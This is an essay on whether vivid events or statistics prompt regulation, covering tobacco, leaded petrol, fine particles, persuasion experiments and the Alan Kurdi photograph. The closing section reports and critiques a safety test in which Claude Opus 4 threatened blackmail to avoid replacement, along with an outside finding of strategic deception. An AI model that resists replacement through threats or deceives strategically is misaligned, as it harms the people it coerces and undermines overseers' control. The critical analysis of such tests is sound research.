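The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on health, published a report on smoking in 1964. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, his committee combined 25 case–control studies of lung cancer, which gave an odds ratio of 5.43, and seven cohort studies, in which smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. The committee set aside two studies by the American Tobacco Company, which had found no extra deaths among its workers. The company had compared the workers with the general public,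 which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

The report was a great media event, but the Surgeon General could only advise. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965. American packets carried a mild written warning from 1966, and cigarette advertising ended on American television and radio in 1971. Photographs of diseased organs on packets came three decades later, and the FDA gained power to regulate tobacco only in 2009. Smoking declined just as slowly. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950, and fewer than 30% did when Doll died in 2005, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005).

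### Lead in petrol

The history of leaded petrol begins with a vivid event in 1924, when American refinery workers who made the lead additive went violently insane and some died. Public health experts argued for a permanent national ban, but the petrol stayed on sale. People forgot the argument so thoroughly that none of the lawyers knew of it when the fuel came before the courts in 1974, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*.

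The doses of lead that reached everyone else left no such sign. According to Fraas (1991), in *The Role of Economic Analysis in Shaping Environmental Policy*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first limited lead in petrol in 1973 mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. People's exposure to lead was a further reason.

In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of lead in the baby teeth of schoolchildren from two towns near Boston. They measured the lead in the dentine, the tissue beneath the enamel, and compared 58 children with high levels to 100 with low levels. None of the children had symptoms of poisoning. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test, and none of 39 other variables the researchers had recorded could explain the gap. Teachers rated the behaviour of 2,146 children and reported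 more problems the more lead a child's teeth contained.

Needleman compared the lead in each child's tooth with that child's performance, which the St. Louis survey could not do. But his evidence persuaded people only through averages, because a loss of four IQ points is not noticeable in an individual child. IQ scores vary so widely (a standard deviation of 15) that a child from the high-lead group would still outscore a child from the low-lead group about 43 times in 100.

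Other explanations remained possible, because children with more lead in their bodies often live in poorer homes. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* describes a 1994 review of 26 studies, which concluded that low exposure may cause a small loss of IQ but cautioned that there could be other explanations. Later research strengthened the case. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites a pooled analysis of 1,333 children from seven cohorts that found deficits even in children whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 micrograms per decilitre, half the American average of the mid-1970s.

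### One chart for a president, and another for a rule

The limits on lead made it slightly harder to get petrol out of each barrel of oil, which mattered after the oil embargo of 1973. In 1979 President Carter was considering whether to stop tightening the limits. Barry Nussbaum, then a young analyst at the EPA, had charted lead in children's blood alongside lead from petrol to support a request for money to remove lead paint from old houses. The blood levels followed the lead in petrol and peaked every summer, which didn't fit paint as the source.

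*A Little Bit of Chart History for Wednesday* (Mother Jones, 2017) gives Nussbaum's account of what happened next. Carter noticed that the lines for black and Hispanic children were very high and said he did not want a policy that would especially harm those groups. He let the reductions continue. Nussbaum doubts that Carter would have known about the difference if the chart had shown a single average line. The chart had no line for white children, perhaps because of the plotting equipment. The account relies on the memory of the man who drew the chart, so it is weaker evidence than a document would be.

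A national survey then supplied better data. The CDC, the American public health agency, reported that average blood lead fell 36.7% between February 1976 and February 1980, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre, with declines at all ages, in all races and in both sexes. The EPA also charted the survey's results, with one line for the lead that refiners used and another for the lead in Americans' blood. The lines fell together over four years and both rose each summer.

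If the two lines had only fallen together, the chart would have been weak evidence, like the British graph of CFCs and ozone, because a designer can choose the scale for each line to make them lie as close as he likes. The summer peaks were much harder to produce by choosing a scale, but the EPA may have misread them. Its analysts attributed them to more driving in summer, whereas Mother Jones attributes them to lead in the soil, which blows back into the air when the ground dries out. If Mother Jones is right, part of the match was due to the season, and the chart looked like stronger proof than it was.

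The EPA's own economists had tested the link in ways the chart did not show. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, found that blood lead followed the previous month's petrol lead more closely than the current month's, as one would expect from the time lead stays in blood. Some of their checks did not depend on the seasons. Blood lead had fallen by 37% in adults and 42% in children, although adults do not generally eat paint. Programmes to remove lead paint had reached only 50,000 of the 30 million homes that contained it. In separate experiments, researchers had changed the isotopes of the lead in petrol to trace it in people's blood. The statistical analysis and the isotope experiments both suggested that petrol supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s.

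The blood data reversed a decision that had been likely to favour the refiners. In 1981 the new Reagan administration began to review the limits on lead in petrol because refiners claimed that the limits cost up to $1 billion a year. During the review the EPA found a strong correlation between lead in petrol and lead in blood, and in 1982 it issued new limits instead of the looser ones the industry had hoped for. This account comes from Fraas, who reviewed the EPA's analyses for the White House budget office and so had little reason to flatter the agency.

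### What the 1985 rule was worth

In March 1985 the EPA announced that it would cut the permitted lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in July and to 0.1 in January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues put the cost to refiners in 1986 at $608 million and counted these benefits, in 1983 dollars:

| Benefit in 1986 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Medical care and extra schooling for children | 600 |
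| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Lower blood pressure in men | 5,897 |

The children's figure is $3,500 for each of the 172,000 children whose blood lead would fall below 25 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which the CDC advised follow-up tests. It excludes lasting damage and children already below that level. The blood pressure figure is by far the largest, but the EPA did not rely on it because the studies behind it had only just appeared. The savings on maintenance and fuel came to $1,101 million, which would have covered the rule's cost without any health benefits.

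The agency reduced all this to one number for the public. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) announced that the rule would "spare 172,000 children from adverse health effects" in 1986 alone. The phrase was easy to grasp but not quite accurate. The economists estimated that further tests would classify only about 70% of children above 25 micrograms as "lead toxic". But they also expected ten times as many children, about 1.7 million, to drop below 15 micrograms, and some studies had found effects at around that level.

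### Fine particles

Fine particles are specks of soot, sulphate and other matter less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, mostly from burning fuel. Very dirty air had visibly killed people, as in the London smog of 1952, but at the pollution levels usual in American cities by the 1970s, no doctor could attribute a particular death to the air.

The Harvard Six Cities study drew random samples of adults between 1974 and 1977 from six places in the eastern and midwestern United States, ranging from Steubenville, a steel town in Ohio, to Portage, a small town in Wisconsin. The researchers asked people about smoking, weight, education and illnesses, and later traced deaths through relatives and official records, as *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* explains. Dockery and colleagues published the results in 1993. After they adjusted for smoking and other such differences,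 people in the most polluted city died at 1.26 times the rate of people in the cleanest (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47), according to *Health effects of ambient air pollution*.

If air pollution caused the whole difference in death rates, it accounted for about a fifth of the deaths in the dirtiest city during the study. Bias could also produce a relative risk as small as 1.26. The study had about 8,000 participants but only six levels of pollution, so anything else that differed between Steubenville and Portage could have contributed to the difference. A 1995 American Cancer Society study of 552,800 adults in 51 cities also linked fine particles to deaths.

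The size of air pollution's effect on mortality remains less certain than its existence. *Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality* lists estimates of 13% to 16% more deaths for every additional 10 micrograms per cubic metre in the Six Cities data, but only 6% in a later analysis of the Cancer Society's data. *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease* reports no link with overall mortality in one cohort of male health professionals.

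The EPA used the two main studies to set its first standard for fine particles in 1997, an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality and refused to publish the records. They eventually gave them to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly. Its team checked both studies and confirmed the main results in 2000. According to *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment*, the team also tested whether income, poverty or unemployment could explain the link in the Cancer Society's data, and found that they did not explain it. The EPA had therefore set the standard using evidence that outsiders could not yet examine. In 1998, Congress had passed a law that gave the public a right to request data from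 much federally funded research.

### Why statistics were enough

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions cause pollution that "may be reasonably anticipated to endanger the public health", so the agency could limit lead in petrol without identifying a particular child whom leaded petrol had poisoned. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, challenged the early limits in court, and in 1976 the judges held that the EPA could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm.

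The EPA had a duty to act on fine particles. Fraas explains that it must set air standards that protect health "with an adequate margin of safety", and that the courts have ruled it may not weigh the cost. A lawsuit by the American Lung Association had also forced it to review the standard by a deadline. Since opponents could not win by arguing that the standard was too expensive, they had a strong reason to attack the data. No agency had a similar power over cigarettes in 1964, although the Surgeon General's committee had stronger statistics than the EPA had for particles.

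Legal power alone was not enough. The EPA had power over lead throughout the 1970s, yet it nearly loosened the limits in 1981. The cost-benefit analysis helped, but it was possible only after the survey had measured the lead in people's blood. A similar analysis in 1973 could have quantified very little of the benefit. Refiners could also meet the 1985 rule with existing equipment, and they were already making unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters.

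### Six famous cases

The table compares the three statistical hazards with the ozone, thalidomide and fallout cases. The first interval runs from the evidence that made each case well known to the first binding control that followed. The second uses other, equally defensible dates.

| Hazard | First evidence | First binding control | Interval | Interval with other dates | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
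| Ozone loss | 1985, Antarctic measurements | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 2 years | 4 years, from the theory of 1974 until the American spray-can ban took effect in 1978 | Makers and users of CFCs |
| Thalidomide | 1961, McBride and Lenz | 1962, American drug law | About 1 year | 3 years, from Weidenbach's case of 1959 | Drug companies, and patients who waited longer for new drugs |
| Fallout | 1961, results from baby teeth | 1963, test ban | 2 years | About 10 years, from the first bone samples | Three governments, which had to test underground |
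| Tobacco | 1950, Doll and Hill | 1965, British ban on television advertising | 15 years | 26 years, from a German study of 1939 | Tobacco companies and broadcasters |
| Leaded petrol | 1979, Needleman | 1982, tighter American limit | 3 years | 49 years, from the refinery deaths of 1924 to the first limit | Refiners, then drivers |
| Fine particles | 1993, Six Cities | 1997, American standard | 4 years | About 17 years, to the deadline for meeting the standard | Power stations, factories and their customers |

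People acted sooner on hazards with a plain sign, whichever set of dates is used. But the longest interval in the table, 49 years, starts from a vivid event, and the baby teeth results were averages. Moving each of these entries to the other group would make the contrast much less clear.

A bigger problem is that all six cases are famous, and all six ended in some control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments act within two years on 30 of every 100 hazards with a vivid sign, and after ten years on 60 of every 100 hazards that only statistics reveal. A list of well-known successes would make vivid evidence look five times as fast, but it would not show that statistical evidence led to action twice as often. Nobody has a list of the failures, and for statistical hazards it would have to include harms that no one has yet counted.

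The cases also differ in ways unrelated to the evidence. Hospitals could replace thalidomide with another sedative, and five companies dominated the production of CFCs. Particles come from thousands of chimneys and millions of engines. Tobacco had few producers too, but they fought the evidence for decades, and their customers were addicted. Comparing dates across only six cases cannot separate at least four competing explanations, which are the kind of evidence, the industry's opposition, the number of producers and the cost of control.

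The history of lead offers a closer comparison. Peeling paint is a visible source, and children who eat it suffer the most extreme poisoning. The United States banned lead from new house paint in 1978 but left most of the old paint on the walls. It almost eliminated lead from petrol, although the harm from petrol was visible only in averages. Schwartz (1994), who had led the EPA's analysis, argues that one reason for the difference was that the EPA had estimated the benefits of its petrol rule in detail. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and the difference in cost is another reason. Removing old paint from millions of homes would cost billions of dollars, whereas refiners could remove lead from petrol for about $500 million a year.

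## Experiments on persuasion and records of public response

Unlike the six historical cases, an experiment can isolate the effect of the kind of evidence, at least on a small scale. Researchers write two messages arguing for the same thing, one using a person's story and the other using figures, and randomly assign people to read one of them. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the messages caused the difference.

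### Stories against statistics

Scholars have run many experiments comparing stories with statistics, and reviews of these experiments conflict. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* cites two reviews that found stories more persuasive and a meta-analysis that found the opposite.

In 1997 Allen and Preiss pooled the experiments then available and found a correlation of 0.101 in favour of statistics over stories, where 0 would mean that the kind of evidence made no difference. With a correlation of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the statistics would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the story about 56 times in 100.

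Even this small advantage disappeared in later experiments. A 2023 meta-analysis of 65 comparisons from 50 studies, with 13,113 participants, found a pooled correlation of 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even at the upper end of that interval, one kind of evidence would be more persuasive than the other only about 53 times in 100.

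An average difference near zero can result from real differences that cancel out. If stories were modestly more persuasive in 30 hypothetical experiments and statistics were more persuasive by the same margin in another 30, the average difference would be zero even though the choice of evidence mattered in all 60. Several researchers have therefore looked for the conditions in which each kind of evidence works better.

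In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs* (2015), Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. They suggest that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, which statistics engage, while intentions depend more on feeling, which stories engage.

*Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) covers only messages about the environment. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pools 14 experiments that questioned people again after an average of two months. Its comparison is broader than the others because it compares stories with any message without a story, such as a brochure that lists reasons. The table shows which kind of message did better.

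| Outcome | Zebregs and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Oschatz and Marker, after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Statistics | Stories, for how serious people thought the risk was | No clear difference |
| Attitudes | Statistics | Statistics, under some conditions | Stories |
| Intentions | Stories | Stories | Stories |

The three analyses agree only about intentions. Oschatz and Marker also found that stories changed people's behavior slightly more than other messages did, but that result is based on four studies with 932 people.

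### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in subject and audience. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Itani and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, was unrelated to health or affected other people. The analysis of 65 comparisons found no overall difference, but it also found that stories did better in health messages that recommended prevention.

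Hazards such as fallout or thalidomide are severe threats to health, so these results suggest that stories should move the parents who face them. But the officials who decide on a regulation mostly decide for strangers, a condition that favours statistics. Experimenters have rarely tested this directly. The closest example is probably *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive*, in which about 1,300 people read about a fictitious drug, either as a story or as plain text, and said how strongly they would support licensing it, which is a decision about other people's medicine. Support averaged 63 among those who read the plain text and 58 among those who read the story.

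The review *Vaccine communication* cites a meta-analysis of health stories, which found that audio and video versions changed attitudes and behaviour, while printed ones had no significant effect. Choi and colleagues also found that video strengthened the effect of stories on people's sense of risk. Statistics influenced attitudes more when the figures were local. In an experiment on vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, people who read a message with both a story and figures felt more at risk than those who read either alone.

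Researchers also disagree about how long the effects last. Oschatz and Marker put the advantage of stories at 0.14 standard deviations immediately after the message and 0.16 at the later measurement, and concluded that it persists. They also found that the advantage shrank by about 0.002 a day. They describe this slope as close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12, most of the effect. If the slope is right, a single story would have little advantage left after a few months.

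### Vivid figures and dull stories

Both stories and statistics can be vivid or dull. The EPA used a vivid statistic when it announced that its petrol rule would "spare 172,000 children". An experiment that compares a gripping story with a dry table therefore varies both the type of evidence and its vividness, so researchers cannot tell which one made the difference.

Baesler and Burgoon separated vividness from type of evidence in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994). They wrote four messages (a vivid story, a plain story, vivid statistics and plain statistics) and measured beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Overall, the statistics were more persuasive than the stories. Both statistical messages still had an effect after 48 hours compared with a control group, but only the vivid statistics did after a week. Neither story had a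 detectable effect at either of the later times.

This result conflicts with the lasting effect of stories that Oschatz and Marker report. But Baesler and Burgoon measured only beliefs, and Oschatz and Marker also found no clear advantage for stories on beliefs. Statistics presented vividly had the longest-lasting effect, and they are more like the maps of the ozone hole and the EPA's chart of lead in blood than like the case of a single malformed infant.

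Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, mostly students. Researchers made messages vivid in a dozen ways, including photographs, concrete words and testimonials. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than less vivid ones, and intentions by 0.39. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

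Even the lower figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported only that vividness made no significant difference, without giving the averages, so the omissions were mainly of experiments that had failed to find an effect. The remaining small studies also leaned towards large effects. Blondé and Girandola thought it unlikely that journals had favoured positive results because their test for such a bias was not significant, but it was close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

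Three of the 43 experiments compared stories with statistics and counted the story as the vivid version. One of them, a small study of 118 Dutch internet users, had an effect of 2.22 on intentions, by far the largest in the analysis. The other two had effects of 0.12 and −0.08 on attitudes. The field has therefore partly mixed the question of whether vividness persuades with the question of whether stories persuade more than statistics.

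Vividness changed attitudes more when the subject was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as testing for HIV. The difference was 0.41, larger than the average effect of vividness. Much of the evidence for vivid messages comes from advertising, so it may have little bearing on warnings about hazards.

Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, and the researchers suspected that the vivid details had distracted them from the argument. Blondé and Girandola also describe a pair of experiments in which people judged a vivid message more persuasive than a pale one, although it had not changed their own attitudes any more. Campaigners who choose an image because it seems powerful could easily make the same mistake.

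### One child or eight

Charities often show a donor one named child rather than the number of children in need. Psychologists call the expected increase in giving the identified victim effect. In 2005 Kogut and Ritov asked 120 people how much they would give towards an expensive treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. Some participants learned the children's names and ages and saw their pictures. These details increased contributions for the single child but not for the group.

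An independent team recently repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, who imagined that they had just earned five dollars and said how much of it they would donate. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number detectably changed the amount, or how much distress or sympathy people felt. The new participants came from a different population and answered online, so the original finding could still hold elsewhere, but the sample was large enough to detect a much weaker effect than Kogut and Ritov reported.

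The wider evidence that identifying a victim increases giving has also weakened. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05. In the largest, with 12,802 people, the correlation was 0.004. When other researchers reanalysed the same experiments and corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, the pooled estimate fell to 0.002.

A related finding may not hold up either. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. People then gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical victims, so the total fell. This would be discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct the appeal of a single case by explaining it. But the *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, which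 found no identified victim effect.

### Fear and the pictures on cigarette packets

Many warnings about hazards try to frighten people. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that such messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. Specialists still disagree about whether to use them. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the CDC favours them, while opponents argue that fear makes people defensive and changes behaviour only in rare cases.

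The leading theory explains how both sides could be right. People who feel threatened first consider whether a remedy works and whether they can carry it out. If they believe both, they deal with the danger. If they don't, they deal with their fear instead by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. A pregnant woman who heard about thalidomide could stop taking it, but a mother in St. Louis could not stop the fallout, and some parents who wrote to the tooth survey were looking for something they could do, such as freezing the milk.

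Most of this research does not measure whether people act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles recorded whether people were vaccinated. In that study, just as many people got the tetanus vaccine whether or not the flipchart they saw was designed to frighten them.

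Pictorial warnings on cigarette packets have better evidence. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015) reviewed 37 experiments with 33,613 participants that compared pictures with text alone, and the pictures did better on most outcomes. Brewer and colleagues (2016) ran the most useful trial, in which they recorded attempts to quit among 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California. Each week for four weeks, the smokers brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes, and staff put pictorial warnings on one group's packets and text-only warnings on the other's.

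In the picture group, 40% tried to quit during the trial, compared with 34% in the text group, or about one more attempt for every 17 smokers. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. Smokers reported these results themselves, and the trial lasted only four weeks. *Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes* describes the pictures as covering the top half of the front and back of the packet and the text as printed on the side, so some of the difference may be due to size and position.

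*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* summarises a second paper on this trial, which found that the pictures drew attention and started conversations but changed almost none of the smokers' beliefs or attitudes. By 2014 American smokers had heard for fifty years that cigarettes cause cancer, so a picture could teach them little. It may have prompted them to act on what they already believed. For a hazard that people have never heard of, a picture would have to both teach them about it and prompt them to act, and this trial offers no evidence that it could.

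### Legislators' inboxes

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff (2023) describe a field experiment on AI policy that tested whether stories work on legislators, who, unlike smokers, decide for others. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Each email contained a story, expert information or, as the control, only background about the organisation. The emails also presented AI as an issue of either competition between countries or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

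Expert information raised this engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices would have responded anyway. If 10% of the control group did, then with about 2,430 offices in each group, 243 would have responded to the control email, 311 to expert information and 326 to the story. Chance could easily produce the gap of 15 offices between the last two, but is unlikely to produce the gap of 68 or more between either of them and the control. On this reading, the content of the email mattered more than its form.

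Offices responded more in legislatures with more professional resources and in states with less experience of AI. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. Schiff and Schiff, in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, date the experiment to late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Legislators have since heard much more about AI, and the stronger response in states with less experience of it suggests that a similar email would now get a weaker response.

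A click shows that somebody in the office was interested, perhaps an assistant. Another field experiment measured something closer to a decision. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly chose which legislators received information about each, to see whether it changed their positions. According to the same programme, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their minds when those colleagues do. If so, evidence that persuades a few specialists can influence many members who never read it, and those specialists are presumably the members most comfortable with statistics.

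### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 photographers found the body of a young Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, lying face down on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw the pictures on social media, and the next day they were on front pages around the world. A conservative estimate put the number of people killed in the Syrian war by then at about 250,000, and organisations had been publishing the rising total for years.

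The Swedish Red Cross opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August, so its records cover the weeks before and after the photograph.

| Period | Average donated per day (Swedish kronor) | Compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | – |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | about 55 times |
| Second week after | 404,626 | about 12 times |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | no significant difference |

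Donations fell by almost four fifths between the first week and the second, although the need did not fall. Between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees a month were seeking asylum in Sweden throughout the period. Worldwide internet searches for "Syria" and "refugees" also jumped and then declined, but stayed above their August level.

Some of the response lasted. The number of people who signed up to give every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and hardly any had cancelled by January. (The published cancellation rate of 0.02% would be a fifth of one donor, so the figure was probably a proportion of 0.02, or about 20 people.) Donors who signed up in the first week kept giving without needing to feel the same shock each month.

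The records have no control group. Large numbers of refugees were crossing into Austria and Germany during the same days, and that news would have brought in some donations without the photograph. But the increase was so sudden and large that the photograph very probably caused much of it.

The hundredfold response is harder to reconcile with experiments in which identifying a victim makes no difference. The Red Cross figures point to a possible explanation. In the first week, the number of donations per day rose more than a hundredfold while the amount donated rose 55-fold, so the average gift fell to about half its earlier size or less. The photograph brought in many new donors but did not make each of them more generous. In an experiment, everyone has read about the sick child before the researcher asks for money, so the design leaves out what the photograph changed most, the number of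 people thinking about refugees.

Governments responded much less than donors. Many countries changed their refugee policies for a time, but in June 2016, after five years of war, 51 US State Department officials were still urging their government to use military force to protect Syrian civilians. Their message relied on numbers, including more than 400,000 dead and 12 million driven from their homes, but it did not change the policy. The psychologists who analysed the donations suggest that governments have to justify their choices, and that national security is easier to defend as a reason than the lives of foreigners. This is a hypothesis, since the deliberations are secret. The officials' proposal also carried serious risks, such as conflict with Russia, that Red Cross donors did not have to consider.

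### What a disaster does to an agenda

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied how governments respond to focusing events. He defines these as events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or point to greater harm in the future, concentrate that harm on a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. A slowly rising death rate meets almost none of these conditions. Birkland followed news coverage and testimony to Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

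Earthquakes and hurricanes both produce vivid pictures of ruined houses, but he found that the response depends on who is ready to use the event. After an earthquake, an organised community of scientists and engineers told Congress they wanted stronger buildings and better research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in March 1989 provided a striking image, and a proposal for legislation already existed. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Congress had also been arguing over Kefauver's drug bill before newspapers reported the thalidomide story. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 was just as dramatic but harder to interpret. Opponents of nuclear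 power treated it as a near-disaster, while its defenders pointed out that the containment building had held.

Experiments cannot show this part of the process, because a participant who reads a message alone has no organisation, draft law or opponent. Birkland's method begins with events dramatic enough to be noticed, and it cannot compare the same earthquake with and without television pictures. Hearings measure attention, and much research on how news coverage affects politics also stops at the agenda without following the issue to a law.

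### From one person's mind to a binding vote

Laboratory and field studies both show that the effect of a single message or image usually fades within weeks unless people commit themselves while it is fresh, as the monthly donors did. They also show that people can act without learning anything new, as the smokers in the packet trial did, and that legislators, like the average reader in the experiments, respond about equally to stories and expert information.

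Experiments and records of public response differ on the size of the effect. The Kurdi photograph multiplied donations many times over, whereas a typical experiment finds a difference too small to notice without statistical analysis. Competition for attention probably explains much of this gap, since experimenters remove that competition and a photograph becomes famous by winning it. But famous photographs are a small, unrepresentative share of those that news agencies publish. Among messages that researchers chose in advance, by contrast, Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a larger lasting advantage in laboratories (0.36) than in the field (0.11), although only four of their studies took place in laboratories.

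Neither kind of study measures whether a group will adopt a burdensome rule for itself, and the effect on a group is not the sum of the effects on individuals. For example, a safety law might need 51 votes to pass in a legislature of 100 members. A campaign might raise each member's probability of voting for it by six percentage points, the same as the gain in quit attempts from the pictures on cigarette packets. If members vote independently, the chance that the law passes changes as follows.

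| Probability that a member votes yes | Chance of at least 51 votes before the campaign | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 26% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Rises from 40% to 46% | About 2% | About 18% |
| Rises from 48% to 54% | About 31% | About 76% |

The same persuasive effect is useless in the first legislature and very likely decisive in the third. An experimenter who measured only the six points could not tell which result to expect without knowing how close the legislature already was. Real members also follow one another, which makes the outcome less predictable than this calculation suggests. A respected specialist who changes sides might bring a dozen votes, and so might a party leader who decides the issue is no longer worth a fight.

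Public response also depends on opponents who would lose money from a proposal. In most persuasion experiments they don't get to reply, whereas the tobacco companies had decades to do so. Participants pay nothing for agreeing, or at most a few hypothetical dollars, while a firm loses money if it cleans up and its competitors don't.

Some decisions need every important party to agree. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution on its own. In 2016 Russia vetoed a ban on military flights over Aleppo, its fifth veto of action on the Syrian war, and donors in Sweden could not have overridden it, however many there were.

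## AI demonstrations and incidents, and what followed them

Most of the persuasion experiments used messages about existing hazards, such as smoking. AI safety researchers often worry about systems that nobody has built yet, so they have no victims to photograph and no deaths to count. Some have instead staged a small danger and recorded what a model did.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a safety report that described one such behavioural test. According to Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, the testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider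 the long-term consequences of its actions. Its only real options were to accept being replaced or to attempt blackmail.

In most of these scenarios, the model threatened to reveal the affair, though Nolan gives no percentage. According to the safety report, the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself but sometimes took extremely harmful actions when the test offered none.

Even a very high rate in this test would reveal little about ordinary use. How often a model blackmails people depends on how often it meets such a situation and how often it then resorts to blackmail, and the test estimates only the second. If, to use invented numbers, the situation arose in one conversation in ten million and the model blackmailed someone in 80% of those, there would be eight cases in every hundred million conversations.

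The headline of Nolan's article did not mention that the engineer was fictional, but the article did, and it called the test "highly contrived". It also reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of the model because Apollo had found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The article placed this comparative finding, which had led experts to recommend a specific decision, well below the story of the affair.

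Anthropic released the finished model under stricter safeguards than it had used for earlier models. Nolan describes the safeguards as protection against theft and misuse, such as using the model to help build weapons, so they were not a response to the blackmail.

In March 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) reposted a remark that a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team had made to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus. The team member said the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. The scenario has also been useful in research, and a later study of emotion features reused a blackmail scenario.

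The team's purpose doesn't make the result false. NASA also chose its colours so that people would see a clear hole in the ozone layer. Those colours could not change the ozone readings, but the people who write a scenario partly determine what the model does in it. If a team tried forty scenarios and published the one that produced blackmail, readers would learn that the behaviour is possible, but they couldn't judge whether it is typical without knowing how many scenarios the team had tried.

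### Borrowed motives and rare failures

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s, and warned that people studying AI risked repeating the ape researchers' mistakes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to the animals and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

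The blackmail test is open to this criticism. The word "blackmail" suggests a person afraid of being shut down, but the experiment recorded only what the model wrote. Language models learn from text that includes many stories in which a threatened character uses a secret. A model told of an affair, a deadline and no other way out might just be continuing the story in the most familiar way.

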